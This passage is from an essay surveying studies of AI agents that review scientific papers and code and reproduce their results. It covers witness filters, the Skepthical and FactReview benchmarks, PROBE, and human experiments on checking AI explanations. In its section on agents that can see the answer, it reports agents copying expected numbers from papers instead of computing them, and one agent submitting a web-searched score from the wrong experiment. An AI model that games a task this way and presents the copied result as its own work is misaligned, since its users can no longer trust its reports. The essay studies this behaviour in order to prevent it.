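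The drop from 100% to 41% has several causes. Salunkhe and colleagues ran each of their four agents once per paper and didn't include the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They checked that the files existed but not that the published results were correct, so some failures may come from errors in the papers. But the agents caused many of the failures. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, and the most common agent error, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

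"The agent could not reproduce this result" is a weak objection unless the reviewer can say what went wrong. Asking the agent how sure it is won't help much. Nadgir and colleagues ran five Codex agents repeatedly on CORE-Bench. The agents solved 93% of tasks but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence was generally no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

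An agent can also run the code successfully and still report the wrong number. Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 failures, and the largest group (18) involved a wrong metric or calculation. In one of these, the agent computed four scores but reported the one for a different experiment. FactReview's matching rule should catch this kind of mistake.

An agent can also help a person reproduce results. Nadgir and colleagues ran a small experiment in which five of them tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes with an agent and sometimes without. Sessions without the agent lasted about 2.1 times as long, and five of those 25 hit the three-hour limit, while none of the sessions with the agent did. The experiment measured time and had no independent record of the correct results, so it doesn't show whether the faster reproductions were also more accurate.

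### When the agent can see the answer

A reviewer normally has the paper, which states the number the rerun should produce, so an agent may copy that number instead of computing it. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this with the ten impossible tasks, where the right answer is that the result can't be reproduced from the available material. Without the paper, both agents recognised all ten in every run. With the paper's PDF in the folder, Claude Code was right 63.3% of the time and Codex 90%. When the agents were wrong, they tended to take the expected number from the text.

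The wording of the request also matters. When the researchers asked for the defensible analysis closest to the published one, accuracy on the impossible tasks was 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex, though there were only ten such tasks. The same instruction raised Codex's score on the full set from 62.1% to 74.1% because Codex gave up less often. A user who looked only at the overall score would have thought the instruction was an improvement.

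An agent that sees a paper's title may be able to get the results without rerunning the experiment. On the social-science tasks in the original CORE-Bench, Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% when they could see the papers' titles and authors. After Alizadeh and colleagues removed these, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. Nadgir and colleagues describe an agent that found its data folder empty, searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a score from the wrong experiment.

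A reviewer that copies a number from the paper instead of computing it will miss flaws, because the copied number always agrees with the paper. A simple precaution is to hide the published value from the agent that runs the code and have a separate program compare the two numbers. The agent still needs to know which dataset, metric and model to use, so someone has to put those in the plan and leave the result out. If the paper is already published, web search also has to be blocked so that the agent can't look up the result. The reader can then find the command that produced the number in the log, and rerun it if the stakes justify it.

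## Does demanding evidence remove false objections, and what does it cost?

A project can use evidence as a filter by dropping every objection that comes without a working witness. The result depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of objections that are true, s the probability that a true objection yields a witness, and f the probability that a false one yields something that passes for a witness, such as a test with a wrong oracle. After filtering,

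precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 60 of 100 objections are true. Assume that the share of true objections that pass the filter, s, is 0.69, the success rate of the best agent in WitnessGym, and that the share of false objections that pass, f, is 0.05. About 41 true objections and 2 false ones then pass, so precision rises from 60% to about 95%. The filter also drops about 19 true objections, or 31% of them.

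The same formula is simpler in odds. Before filtering, the odds that an objection is true are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The filter multiplies these odds by s/f, which is 13.8 here. If false objections yielded apparent witnesses as often as true ones, the filter would discard objections without making the rest more reliable.

| p | s | f | Precision after filtering | True objections lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
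| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 95% | 31% |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 81% | 31% |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 84% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 78% | 31% |

The 0.18 in the third row is the success rate of WitnessGym's weakest agent. Even that agent would raise precision a good deal if its f were as low as 0.05, but it would lose most of the true objections. A weak agent probably has a higher f, since it makes more mistakes in its tests.

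Higher precision doesn't always leave the user better off. In the invented example from the start, a true finding saves 60 minutes, checking each finding takes 15, and a false alarm wastes 10 more. If 60 of 100 findings are true, the user saves 1,700 minutes without the filter and about 1,810 with it. The difference is small because the filter also removes some true findings, which cancels most of the gain. If a true finding saved more than about 66 minutes, the user would do better without the filter. The filter helps much more when the reviewer is poor. If only 30 of 100 findings are true, the user loses 400 minutes without the filter and saves about 840 with it.

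These calculations assume that a witness doesn't speed up checking. If it cut the checking time from 15 minutes to 5, the filtered findings in the first case would save about 2,250 minutes.

### The Skepthical benchmark

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested whether reviewers that calculate and look things up do better on scientific papers. They inserted 357 errors into 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Each paper had a clean copy and three altered copies, which normally contained four errors each: a misused citation, a wrong number, a mathematical mistake and a general problem such as a contradiction between sections.

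The errors ranged from subtle to blatant. In one paper, the number of dwarf galaxies was 140 in the abstract but 14 in the body. Another paper reported a 200-fold speed-up, from 13 hours to 4 minutes. The researchers changed the 4 minutes to 6, an error a reader can catch with one division.

They compared twelve reviewers, one of them only on the astrophysics papers. Their own reviewer, Skepthical, tries to check its evidence before it objects. For numbers, it works like this:

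1. Two models from different companies list the paper's numerical statements. For each one they give the printed number, the kind of check it needs and a quotation of at least eight words.
2. A program keeps only the statements on which both models agree.
3. Another model sees the quotation and the kind of check, but not the number, and reports which number is printed there. If it gives a different number, the program drops the statement.
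4. Python does the arithmetic, such as adding up a table column and comparing the sum with the printed total.

Another model then reads the whole paper for numerical errors that these steps missed. Skepthical marks this model's findings as not mechanically verified and drops any whose quotation isn't in the paper.

Skepthical tests equations with computer algebra and checks that their units match. It also downloads the cited papers and compares them with the reviewed paper's claims about them. To find general problems, several models only read the paper. A Skepthical review therefore contains both executable critiques and objections that no executed check supports.

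### Prompts, tools and enforced checks

Zubeldia and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 with and without tools and with three prompts. The shortest prompt is a single sentence asking for a referee report. The next has 471 words and lists the kinds of error to look for. The longest has nearly 6,000 words and contains Skepthical's full instructions. In the runs with tools, the model worked inside Claude Code, where it could run Python and fetch preprints.

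The table gives the share of inserted errors found and, for the clean copies, the share of all objections that the judges called clearly false.

| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | False objections, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False objections, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence, no tools | 36.7% | 1.0% | 43.9% | 5.9% |
| One sentence, tools | 28.8% | 7.4% | 34.4% | 7.4% |
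| 471 words, no tools | 52.5% | 19.3% | 65.9% | 10.9% |
| 471 words, tools | 53.1% | 16.7% | 66.7% | 12.0% |
| Full instructions, no tools | 53.3% | 5.2% | 72.2% | 11.5% |
| Full instructions, tools | 61.0% | 3.5% | 73.3% | 6.8% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% | 76.7% | 4.0% |

The prompt made the biggest difference. With tools available, replacing the one-sentence prompt with the full instructions raised detection by 32 percentage points in astrophysics and 39 in machine learning. In the astrophysics runs, the agent given the one-sentence prompt read the PDF and replied without writing any scripts. With the full instructions, it wrote and ran 21 longer Python scripts.

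Tools helped only when the prompt gave detailed instructions for using them. In astrophysics, tools with the full instructions raised detection of numerical errors by 12.0 points and of mathematical errors by 16.4 points, both statistically significant. They made no significant difference in machine learning, where the papers had fewer numerical and mathematical statements to check. With a one-sentence prompt, the model found significantly fewer errors with tools than without them in both astrophysics and machine learning.

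Tools affect false objections less consistently. Under the full instructions, the share of false objections fell from 5.2% to 3.5% in astrophysics and from 11.5% to 6.8% in machine learning. Under the one-sentence prompt, it rose in both fields. These shares are based on few false objections, so small differences may be due to chance.

Requiring the reviewer to fetch cited papers made a clear difference in finding citation errors in astrophysics. Claude Code had the same instructions as Skepthical and could download preprints, but it never fetched a cited paper. Skepthical, which cannot skip that step, found 46.7% of the errors, against Claude Code's 26.7%. In machine learning, Claude Code found slightly more (60.0% against 53.3%, not a significant difference), possibly because the models' training had already covered that literature well. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the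 requirement, because Skepthical also combines models from three companies.

Without any tools, GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning, which is not significantly different from Skepthical. But 17.1% and 21.4% of its objections on clean copies were false, compared with 2.8% and 4.0% of Skepthical's. This difference is the best sign in this benchmark that checking the evidence removes false objections without lowering recall. Its reliability depends on how the researchers decided that an objection was false.

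### Who decided that an objection was false

Skepthical made 3 false objections out of 106 in astrophysics and 4 out of 99 in machine learning. Some reviewers without tools had similarly low rates, but mainly because they rarely objected to mathematics or numbers. In machine learning, for example, 3.5% of objections from Gemini 3.1 Pro with the one-sentence prompt were false, but it found only 11% of the inserted errors.

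Objections about mathematics were the least reliable. Among the systems built on leading models, the judges rejected 30% of mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, but only 3% of general objections. Mathematical objections made up half of all the false ones. They also made up most of the extra false objections that the 471-word prompt produced in astrophysics. Asking a model to look for mathematical errors can therefore easily lead it to report errors that don't exist.

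In machine learning, GPT-5.5 raised 12 false objections with the one-sentence prompt and 9 with the full instructions. Its false share still rose from 9.2% to 13.0%, because the full instructions cut the total number of objections from 131 to 69. Most of those that disappeared were general objections, which are rarely wrong.

A model first picked out the clear objections from each review and left out the tentative ones. Python code then tested the numerical objections, and panels of models judged those about citations and general problems. Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematical objections. If that module wrongly decides that an equation is false, Skepthical raises the objection and the module later confirms it. If another reviewer correctly objects to an equation that the module wrongly accepts, the objection counts as false. Skepthical's advantage is therefore probably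 overstated, by an unknown amount.

No person checked these verdicts, and agreement among the models that judged general objections was only moderate, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.58. Skepthical also made more model calls than its competitors. A simpler reviewer given the same amount of computing might have closed part of the gap, but Zubeldia and colleagues did not test one.

### How many true objections had a check behind them

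The benchmark also gives a rough idea of s for different kinds of error. Zubeldia and colleagues had Claude check whether each error identified by Skepthical's astrophysics reviews also appeared in the section written by the matching specialist module.

| Kind of error | Found anywhere in the review | Found in the specialist section | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 36 | 27 | 75% |
| Citation | 21 | 11 | 52% |
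| Mathematical | 31 | 7 | 23% |

A reader who accepted only the specialist sections would lose 43 of these 88 true objections. The loss would be greatest in mathematics, where most of the correct objections came from models that had only read the paper. The numerical section also includes some findings that no calculation supports, so a strict filter could remove slightly more true objections.

When Skepthical missed an error in a number or citation, the usual reason was that it had never selected the statement for checking. To limit costs, it checks at most ten cited statements in its first pass and three more in a second. Checking more statements would probably raise s for these errors.

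### What FactReview's "false support" counts

FactReview, the system that reruns authors' code, labels a claim Supported, Flawed, Questioned or Unverified, where Unverified means that there is too little evidence to decide. Yue and colleagues report that it gave the label Supported to 6.8% of the claims that human annotators had labelled Flawed or Questioned. This "false support" rate does not measure how often FactReview raises false objections.

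The comparison covers 300 papers. "Direct" is a single call to a language model, and DeepReviewer 2.0 and ReviewGrounder are dedicated paper reviewers.

| System | Problematic claims labelled Supported | Problematic claims caught | Sound claims labelled Supported | All four labels, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 29.6% | 43.7% | 76.8% | 56.9% |
| DeepReviewer 2.0 | 23.4% | 57.8% | 73.5% | 63.2% |
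| ReviewGrounder | 20.7% | 61.3% | 75.9% | 65.6% |
| Claude Code | 16.8% | 68.9% | 80.4% | 71.5% |
| Codex | 15.3% | 70.6% | 81.7% | 72.8% |
| FactReview | 6.8% | 76.4% | 77.6% | 79.2% |

FactReview endorsed 207 of the 3,050 problematic claims, less than half of Codex's 468. But it also withheld support from 903 of the 4,033 sound claims, compared with 738 for Codex. FactReview labeled these 903 claims Flawed, Questioned or Unverified, and only the first two labels are objections. Yue and colleagues don't report how many of the 903 got each label, so FactReview could have falsely objected to anywhere from 0% to 22% of the sound claims.

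FactReview's software proposed the list of claims used to score all the systems. Annotators then removed invalid claims and added missing ones, but the list may still favour FactReview, because a claim that a system doesn't mention counts as Unverified. Any such bias probably doesn't explain FactReview's whole lead. The claims Codex extracted matched the list about as well as FactReview's did. Yue and colleagues also scored the systems on concerns from public human reviews, which were chosen without using FactReview. FactReview caught 74.6% of those concerns and Codex 68.3%, a gap similar to the one in the table.

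### Demanding more evidence before approval

FactReview has a setting, called the gate, that determines how much evidence a claim needs before the system labels it Supported. Let m be the number of checks that apply to a claim, such as a literature search or code inspection, and n the number that return sufficient support.

- Lenient: n ≥ 1
- Moderate: n ≥ 2m/3, rounded up
- Strict: n = m

A claim with four applicable checks needs one, three or four of them to succeed, depending on the level of the label. Contradicting evidence can block the label at any level.

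The results in the table use the moderate gate. Under the lenient gate, FactReview labelled 84.7% of sound claims and 10.4% of problematic claims as Supported. Moving from the lenient to the moderate gate prevented about 110 wrong endorsements but also removed about 290 correct ones. The witness filter has the same kind of tradeoff, but it restricts objections rather than approvals.

Yue and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The literature search mattered most. Without it, the share of problematic claims that FactReview caught fell by 14.6 percentage points. Without the check of experimental design, false support nearly doubled to 12.7%, while the share of sound claims labelled Supported rose to 80.2%.

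Running code had a smaller effect. On the 28 papers that came with code, turning execution off raised false support from 6.5% to 8.0% and lowered the share of sound claims labelled Supported from 80.0% to 76.8%. These changes amount to about 8 of 510 problematic claims and 22 of 680 sound ones, so execution did more to confirm sound claims than to prevent wrong endorsements. The small effect is unsurprising, since only eight of the 28 papers produced a usable run.

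Collecting evidence also isn't enough if a model can interpret it freely. In FactReview, a language model judges whether each piece of evidence is sufficient, and a program then applies fixed rules to choose the label. Yue and colleagues tested letting a model choose the label itself, given the same evidence, the same judgements of sufficiency and the complete rules. Although the rules specified when not to approve a claim, false support rose to 12.4%, and the share of problematic claims caught fell from 76.4% to 71.3%.

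### How many extra findings people accepted

The share of FactReview's findings that people accepted after checking them is a closer measure of false objections. Yue and colleagues asked ten master's and PhD students with reviewing experience to judge findings on 36 papers. These were findings that the paper's human reviewers had not raised, which are the most likely to be false objections. The students first judged each finding against the paper, then saw the system's evidence and judged again. A finding counted as accepted only if it passed both times. The students weren't told which system had produced it.

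The students accepted 84.6% of FactReview's extra findings and 72.9% of Codex's. The rest include findings they couldn't settle and findings whose evidence didn't justify the label, so not all of them are false objections. The students may also have accepted some false findings that came with convincing evidence.

Codex had the same verification instructions as FactReview and could also run code, so this did not compare reviewing with evidence to reviewing without it. The main differences, as with Claude Code and Skepthical, were that FactReview built its checks into the procedure and used fixed rules to decide the outcome.

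### PROBE: what a proof of concept lets through

In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) measured whether findings about code are real and whether anybody cares about them. They collected 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 open-source projects on 1 January 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Coding agents using ten different models then searched the 1 January versions for bugs.

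The researchers had a panel of language models check whether 900 findings, 100 from each of nine models, were real. Two models judged each finding, and two stronger ones took over if the first two disagreed. The researchers told all of the judges to produce a proof of concept, a demonstration that the bug occurs on a real user input. The panel confirmed 731 findings, rejected 130 and reached no verdict on 39, so it confirmed 85% of those it decided. Validation cost $0.86 per finding.

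A researcher also graded 180 of the findings without seeing the panel's verdicts, which gives a rough measurement of f.

| Researcher's verdict | Panel confirmed | Panel rejected | No panel verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real bug | 103 | 0 | 0 | 103 |
| Not a bug | 9 | 19 | 6 | 34 |
| Unsure | 35 | 5 | 3 | 43 |

The panel confirmed 9 (26%) of the 34 findings that the researcher had rejected. That is about five times the 5% assumed at the start. With only 34 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 15% to 43%. If f were 26% in the opening example, precision after filtering would be about 80% instead of 95%.

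The panel kept all 103 findings that the researcher considered real, so its s was 100%. With p at 0.6, a filter like this would raise precision to 85% without losing any true objections. But the researcher was unsure about 43 other findings, and the clear cases were probably the easiest to demonstrate. The researcher may also have been wrong about some of the nine. The panel's demonstrations also didn't have to pass on repaired code, and requiring that should lower f where a repair exists.

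### When a demonstrated flaw doesn't matter

Most of the findings were real, but few matched anything maintainers had fixed. In full audits, between 4.8% and 8.1% of an agent's findings matched a bug in the reference set. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest recall, at 20.8%. Stronger models and longer reasoning mostly increased the number of findings rather than the share that matched.

The 8.1% should be compared with a figure well below 100%, because maintainers will go on fixing old bugs. From the pace of repairs so far, Paina and colleagues estimate that an agent that found exactly the bugs maintainers would fix within five to ten years would score only 26% to 47%. The reference set also contains mistakes, and a manual check rejected 12 of 100 bugs. Even so, the researchers estimate that maintainers would leave more than two thirds of the agents' valid findings unfixed for at least ten years.

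A proof of concept shows that some input makes the program go wrong, but not that anyone will use that input or be harmed by the result. Suppose an invoicing program calculates the wrong weekday for dates before 1583. The objection is true, and a reviewer can demonstrate the bug with one line of code, but it won't affect any customer because no invoice will have a date that early. Fixing it would take time and might break something that works.

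The agents tended towards bugs that are easy to demonstrate. About 84% of their findings needed only a particular input to appear, compared with 74% of the bugs that maintainers fixed. Bugs that appear only in a particular environment, such as one version of a library, made up 10.8% of the maintainers' fixes and 4.7% of the agents' findings. Bugs that somebody has to see in the output were also more common among the fixes (3.8% against 0.7%). Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings but 9.9% of the fixes. The most common fix, at 18.0%, was for a supported kind of input that the code had failed to handle, but such bugs made up only 7.7% of the agents' findings. Requiring a witness for every objection would probably push reviewers further towards bugs that a single input can expose.

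In one comparison, searching with tests from the start improved precision but found fewer of the known bugs. Paina and colleagues ran an older tool, agentic-pbt, which uses property-based testing. It generates many inputs and checks that a general rule holds for all of them. On the Python projects, 15.5% of its 97 findings matched a maintainer's repair, compared with 6.7% of the 1,412 findings from an ordinary audit with the same model. But it recovered only 0.9% of the known bugs, compared with 6.1% for the audit. The tests may not be the reason for the better precision, because an agent that reports only a few findings may simply choose the more obvious ones. When the same model searched every project in a single session with a basic prompt, it reported just 65 findings, and 32.3% of them matched a repair.

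A bug that stays unfixed isn't necessarily unimportant, since maintainers may not know about it or may lack the time to fix it. Paina and colleagues reply that if time were the only obstacle, fixed and unfixed bugs would be of the same types, and they are not. That addresses the lack of time, but maintainers may still be unaware of some types of bugs. They are more likely to hear about a crash than about a formula that returns a plausible but slightly wrong number, and wrong arithmetic is the type of bug that agents report most often. In scientific software, such a bug could affect published results for years without anyone asking for a fix.

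## Do people check grounded critiques faster and more accurately?

Evidence saves a reader time only if checking it is quicker than investigating the objection from scratch. Sometimes the evidence doesn't settle the matter, and the reader has to investigate anyway. Let d be the time a full investigation takes, v the time it takes to check the evidence, and q the probability that the evidence settles whether the objection is true. With evidence, the reader spends v + (1 − q)d on average, so the evidence saves time when

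v < q × d

In the invented example used so far, a finding takes 15 minutes to check. Suppose a reader can check a failing test in 5 minutes, and this settles whether the finding is correct four times out of five. The average checking time falls to 8 minutes (5 + 0.2 × 15). A reviewer that is right only 30% of the time then saves its user 3 minutes per finding instead of wasting 4. But if the test is so long that it takes 13 minutes to read, the average rises to 16 minutes, and the reader would do better to ignore the test.

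A reader can also save time by believing the reviewer without checking. Time measurements therefore mean little unless researchers also count how many false objections people accept.

### Explanations that a person can verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) surveys experiments in which a person makes a decision after seeing an AI system's recommendation and an explanation of it. Fok and Weld asked when the person and the system together do better than either alone. They argue that an explanation helps only as far as it lets the person verify the recommendation. For a single decision, they think it matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes how the system reached its answer.

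One of their examples is a maze. If the system only reports that there is a way out, the person must solve the maze or trust the system. If the system draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. A failing test can save work in the same way, because the reviewer has already found the problem and the reader only has to confirm it.

A highlighted sentence can settle some questions but not others. One from a trusted source settles whether Einstein was born in Ulm. But a sentence praising a film's special effects doesn't settle whether the review is positive, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible. Similarly, a single quotation from a paper can settle whether the paper reports 112 patients, but rarely whether it exaggerates its findings.

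Fok and Weld list 29 experimental comparisons, on tasks such as predicting reoffending, judging film reviews and answering trivia questions. In all five where the explanation let people verify the answer, the person and the system together beat either one alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. The pattern may be slightly exaggerated, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results had been published. None of the tasks involved reviewing code or an experiment.

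Checking the evidence for a claim can often confirm the claim but not refute it. A valid path drawn through a maze proves that the maze has a way out, but if the drawn path crosses a wall, there may still be another route. Similarly, a mistake in a reviewer's test doesn't show that the code is correct. A reader who finds such a mistake must either drop an objection that may be true or investigate it from scratch, in which case checking the test has only added time.

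An objection that compares things needs evidence about each of them. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the system says which exit is nearest. They expect, but did not test, that drawing only the path to that exit would do little to help a person check the answer, because the person must still find the other two paths, and that drawing all three would help. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who objects that a well-tuned baseline would beat the new method should provide runs of both methods under the same conditions.

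Verifiable advice can raise accuracy even if it is usually wrong. In one of Fok and Weld's calculations, a person who working alone is right 80% of the time gets advice that is right 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the advice is right, their accuracy rises to 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8). The calculation leaves out the time spent checking, and nine out of ten of this person's checks would be on wrong advice.

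### What a reader must check in a failing test

The shortened Django test, which saves a message with an empty tag and loads it again, has four lines inside the function. To trust it, a reader must check:

- The assertion. Is Django supposed to return an empty string here?
- The input. Can a real website create a message with an empty tag, or does this happen only in the test?
- The code under test. Do `MessageEncoder` and `MessageDecoder` come from Django, or did the reviewer write substitutes?
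- The output. Did the run fail at the assertion, or did it stop earlier because of a missing library or setting?

The reader doesn't have to search Django's message code for the faulty condition, and this is where the time saving comes from.

Checking the assertion takes the most knowledge, because the correct behaviour isn't written in the test. Fok and Weld point out that people can verify an answer only if they know enough about the task to recognise a valid one. Even in the maze, they must know what counts as a valid path. A reader who doesn't know that a message without a tag should hold `None` could approve a test with a wrong assertion as quickly as one with a correct assertion. The reviewer can make this check easier by quoting the sentence in the documentation or bug report that the assertion is based on.

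Longer tests take longer to check. Many tests replace a database or a network service with an imitation that returns fixed answers, so the reader must decide whether the real one would return the same answers. Agents in WitnessGym found it harder to write tests for bugs that lie behind many function calls. Such tests are probably harder to read as well, though Qi and colleagues did not measure reading time.

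### Reviewing papers with a report prepared in advance

Yue and colleagues measured how long people take to review a paper with and without help. They used the same ten students and 36 papers as in their test of FactReview's extra findings. Three students reviewed each paper, one working alone, one with a report by Codex, and one with a report by FactReview. The students had not seen their papers before, and the researchers balanced the order of the conditions. Judges who didn't know what help each student had then matched the students' findings to a list of known problems in each paper.

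| Help | Known problems found per paper | Minutes per paper | Minutes per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 95.6 | 17.1 |
| Codex report | 7.1 | 33.7 | 4.7 |
| FactReview report | 9.4 | 24.8 | 2.6 |

The Codex report saved students 62 minutes and the FactReview report saved them 71, so most of the saving did not depend on which report they had. The choice of report mattered more for the number of problems found. Students with FactReview found 3.8 more problems than students working alone and 2.3 more than students with Codex.

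Review time was measured from when a student opened the paper to when the student submitted the review, so it included reading the report and checking its evidence. It did not include producing the report, which the systems had done in advance with up to an hour per paper. That wait makes no difference to an editor who orders reports overnight, but a reviewer who had to wait the full hour for FactReview would finish after about 85 minutes, only 11 minutes sooner than without help.

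The results don't show whether the students became more accurate. Yue and colleagues counted the true problems in each review but did not report how many false objections the students passed on. The students had to give a location or outside evidence for every finding, but they could copy either from the report. When they judged FactReview's extra findings one at a time, they accepted all but about 15% of them. They may have been less careful when they had a whole review to finish.

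The list of known problems may also favour FactReview, whose software drafted the claims. A true problem that an unaided student noticed didn't count if it was missing from the list.

Even with help, the students probably reported fewer than half of the known problems. Yue and colleagues' totals imply that the 60 papers they sampled from averaged at least 22 known problems each. The students may have left out minor problems on purpose or stopped once they had enough for a review.

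In an earlier part of the study, the students listed and judged each paper's claims without help. They reached no decision on 53.6% of the claims they listed, which they labelled Unverified. FactReview reached a decision on about 69% of those claims, though not necessarily the right one.

The study can't show what executable evidence contributes. Codex could run code too, and no group received a report with the evidence removed. Only 12 of the 60 papers came with code, so the sample of 36 probably contained about seven of them. Most papers with code never produced a usable run, so the students worked mostly with evidence from the literature, the derivations and the design of the experiments.

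### Quoted passages and model explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared different kinds of support for the same answers, some of which were deliberately wrong. They asked 162 members of the public to check facts that a language model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each participant judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. For example, an answer might place a Scottish study in Canada.

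One group had the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search. The last group saw a language model's explanation and could not open the article.

| Support | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | All answers judged correctly | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% |
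| Explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 41% |

The times cover only answers that people judged correctly. Irons and colleagues plot the last column without printing the numbers, but they follow approximately from the others. If w is the share of wrong answers that people caught, then

accuracy − acceptance = 0.6w − 0.3

For the explanation group, the left side is −0.057, which gives w ≈ 0.41. This group did significantly worse on wrong answers than either of the other groups.

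Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People with explanations accepted about 98% of the correct answers, which nearly made up for the errors they missed. If the researchers had reported only speed and overall accuracy, explanations would have seemed beneficial.

Suppose readers of code reviews behaved the same way and 30 of 100 objections were false. Readers with explanations would accept about 18 of the false objections, while readers with passages would accept about 6. But readers with passages would also reject about 11 of the 70 true objections, compared with about 6 for readers with the full source. Three paragraphs don't always contain enough to confirm an answer, especially one that summarises several parts of an article. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may tend to reject answers they can't fully check.

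People with explanations did not seem to notice that they were missing more errors. Average confidence was 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in every group. Participants who saw explanations trusted them no more than other participants trusted the passages or the article, but they placed more trust in the AI system that produced the answers.

This was a hard test of explanations because the researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes argued that the answer was wrong instead. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. A language-model reviewer that defends its own objection in free text gives the reader a similar explanation. Still, a programmer who is responsible for the code may read more critically than a participant paid to check facts about birds.

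### How often people open the evidence

People often have both an explanation and the evidence behind it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online participants eight claims to assess. An AI system predicted whether each claim was true or false and gave a level of certainty. Half of the predictions were wrong. Participants could click to open two evidence documents in the same window. They then chose whether to use the prediction or do more research, with a limit of five minutes per claim.

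One group received an explanation of the verdict, another received an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and the third received only a restatement of the verdict and the certainty. Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened a document.

| Explanation | Opened both documents every time | Correct predictions used | Wrong predictions used |
|---|---|---|---|
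| None | 83% | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Of the verdict | 57% | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the uncertainty | 55% | 71.4% | 32.1% |

People with explanations opened the evidence less often, but they did not use wrong predictions significantly more often. This differs from what Irons and colleagues found, perhaps because participants here could check the explanations, which quoted specific parts of the evidence, against the documents. The studies also used different tasks and materials, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

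Participants could see the evidence with one click, but they still used more than a third of the wrong predictions. About a third of the predictions they used were wrong, which is better than the half they started with but still high. They also lost nothing by choosing more research, whereas a programmer who investigates an objection loses time. Warren and colleagues did not compare the groups' decision times, so their experiment doesn't show whether explanations made people faster.

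The evidence may have attracted so many readers because it was easy to reach. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. A review tool would therefore probably work better if it showed a test and its output beside the objection instead of linking to a log on another page.

People who open the evidence can still judge it badly. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was credible. Readers may likewise trust a recomputed number or a test's output more than they should.

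Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, collected ratings from authors whose papers a language-model system had reviewed. Across 38 sessions, these authors agreed with 68% of the weaknesses they rated and 92% of the strengths. The study did not record how long they took to check a comment or whether their verdicts were right. Authors also have a reason to prefer praise of their own work.

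### The missing comparison

None of the experiments described here had developers or researchers judge the same objections with and without a runnable test. Yue and colleagues came close by having students judge each extra finding before and after seeing the evidence. But they published only the share of findings that passed both times, so we can't tell how often the evidence changed a student's judgment. The evidence also included much more than executed code.

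If Fok and Weld are right, a failing test should help a reader who knows what the code is supposed to do. But it could also work like the explanations in Irons and colleagues' experiment and persuade people who see "failed" and read no further. In ExecCritic, weak tests that failed cleanly misled the repairing agents, and they might mislead people too.

An experiment could settle this by giving developers a mixture of true and false objections and randomly choosing whether each comes as prose, with a line number or with a test. It would have to record how long developers take and what share of the false objections they accept. Some of the false objections would need convincing tests that expect the wrong result. Otherwise developers could score well by accepting every objection that came with a test. Judging by the panel in PROBE, about one false objection in four might be a realistic share.

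## Which experimental flaws resist being turned into runnable checks?

A failing test or a rerun can help a reader only if the reviewer manages to produce one. Most human comments in code review never became tests, and objections to experiments meet further obstacles. A reviewer can turn such an objection into a run if four conditions hold:

- The artefacts exist, or the reviewer can rebuild them.
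- The author, the reviewer and the reader agree on the oracle.
- The run is affordable in time, money and equipment.
- The flaw lies in something the researchers did. If it lies in something they left out, there is nothing to execute.

The leaky script from the start meets all four conditions. The reviewer has the file, nobody disputes that test labels must not affect the choice of features, the run takes seconds, and the fault is a line in the script. Other flaws fail to meet at least one condition.

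| Flaw | Example | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported trials | A team trains 20 variants and publishes the best | The paper leaves out the other 19, and their logs may be gone |
| Costly training | A model took weeks to train on a thousand graphics cards | The run is not affordable |
| Missing baseline or control | A new forecasting method has no comparison with a simple average | Nobody ran the comparison |
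| Confounding | The new model also trained for twice as long | Nobody ran the version that would separate the two causes |
| Metric that doesn't measure the stated quality | A reading-level formula stands in for patients' understanding | There is no agreed oracle |
| Conclusion wider than the data | Tests on English news support a claim about all text | The other data are absent, and people disagree about how far a result extends |

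Unreported trials are hard to detect with a runnable check because a rerun can reproduce the published result without revealing them. Suppose a paper tests 20 equally good variants and reports only the best score. If the scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the best will on average be 1.87 standard deviations, or about 0.75 points, above their shared mean. A reviewer who runs the published variant with the published seed will get the same score again and see no sign of the 19 scores the paper left out.

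When training is expensive, the reviewer knows exactly what to run but can't pay for it. If one training run takes 2,000 GPU-hours at $2 an hour, comparing two methods on five seeds each costs $40,000. A missing baseline may be cheap to run, but the reviewer has to build it first. To check a suspected confound, the reviewer must also guess which of several differences produced the result.

### Disagreement about what counts as a flaw

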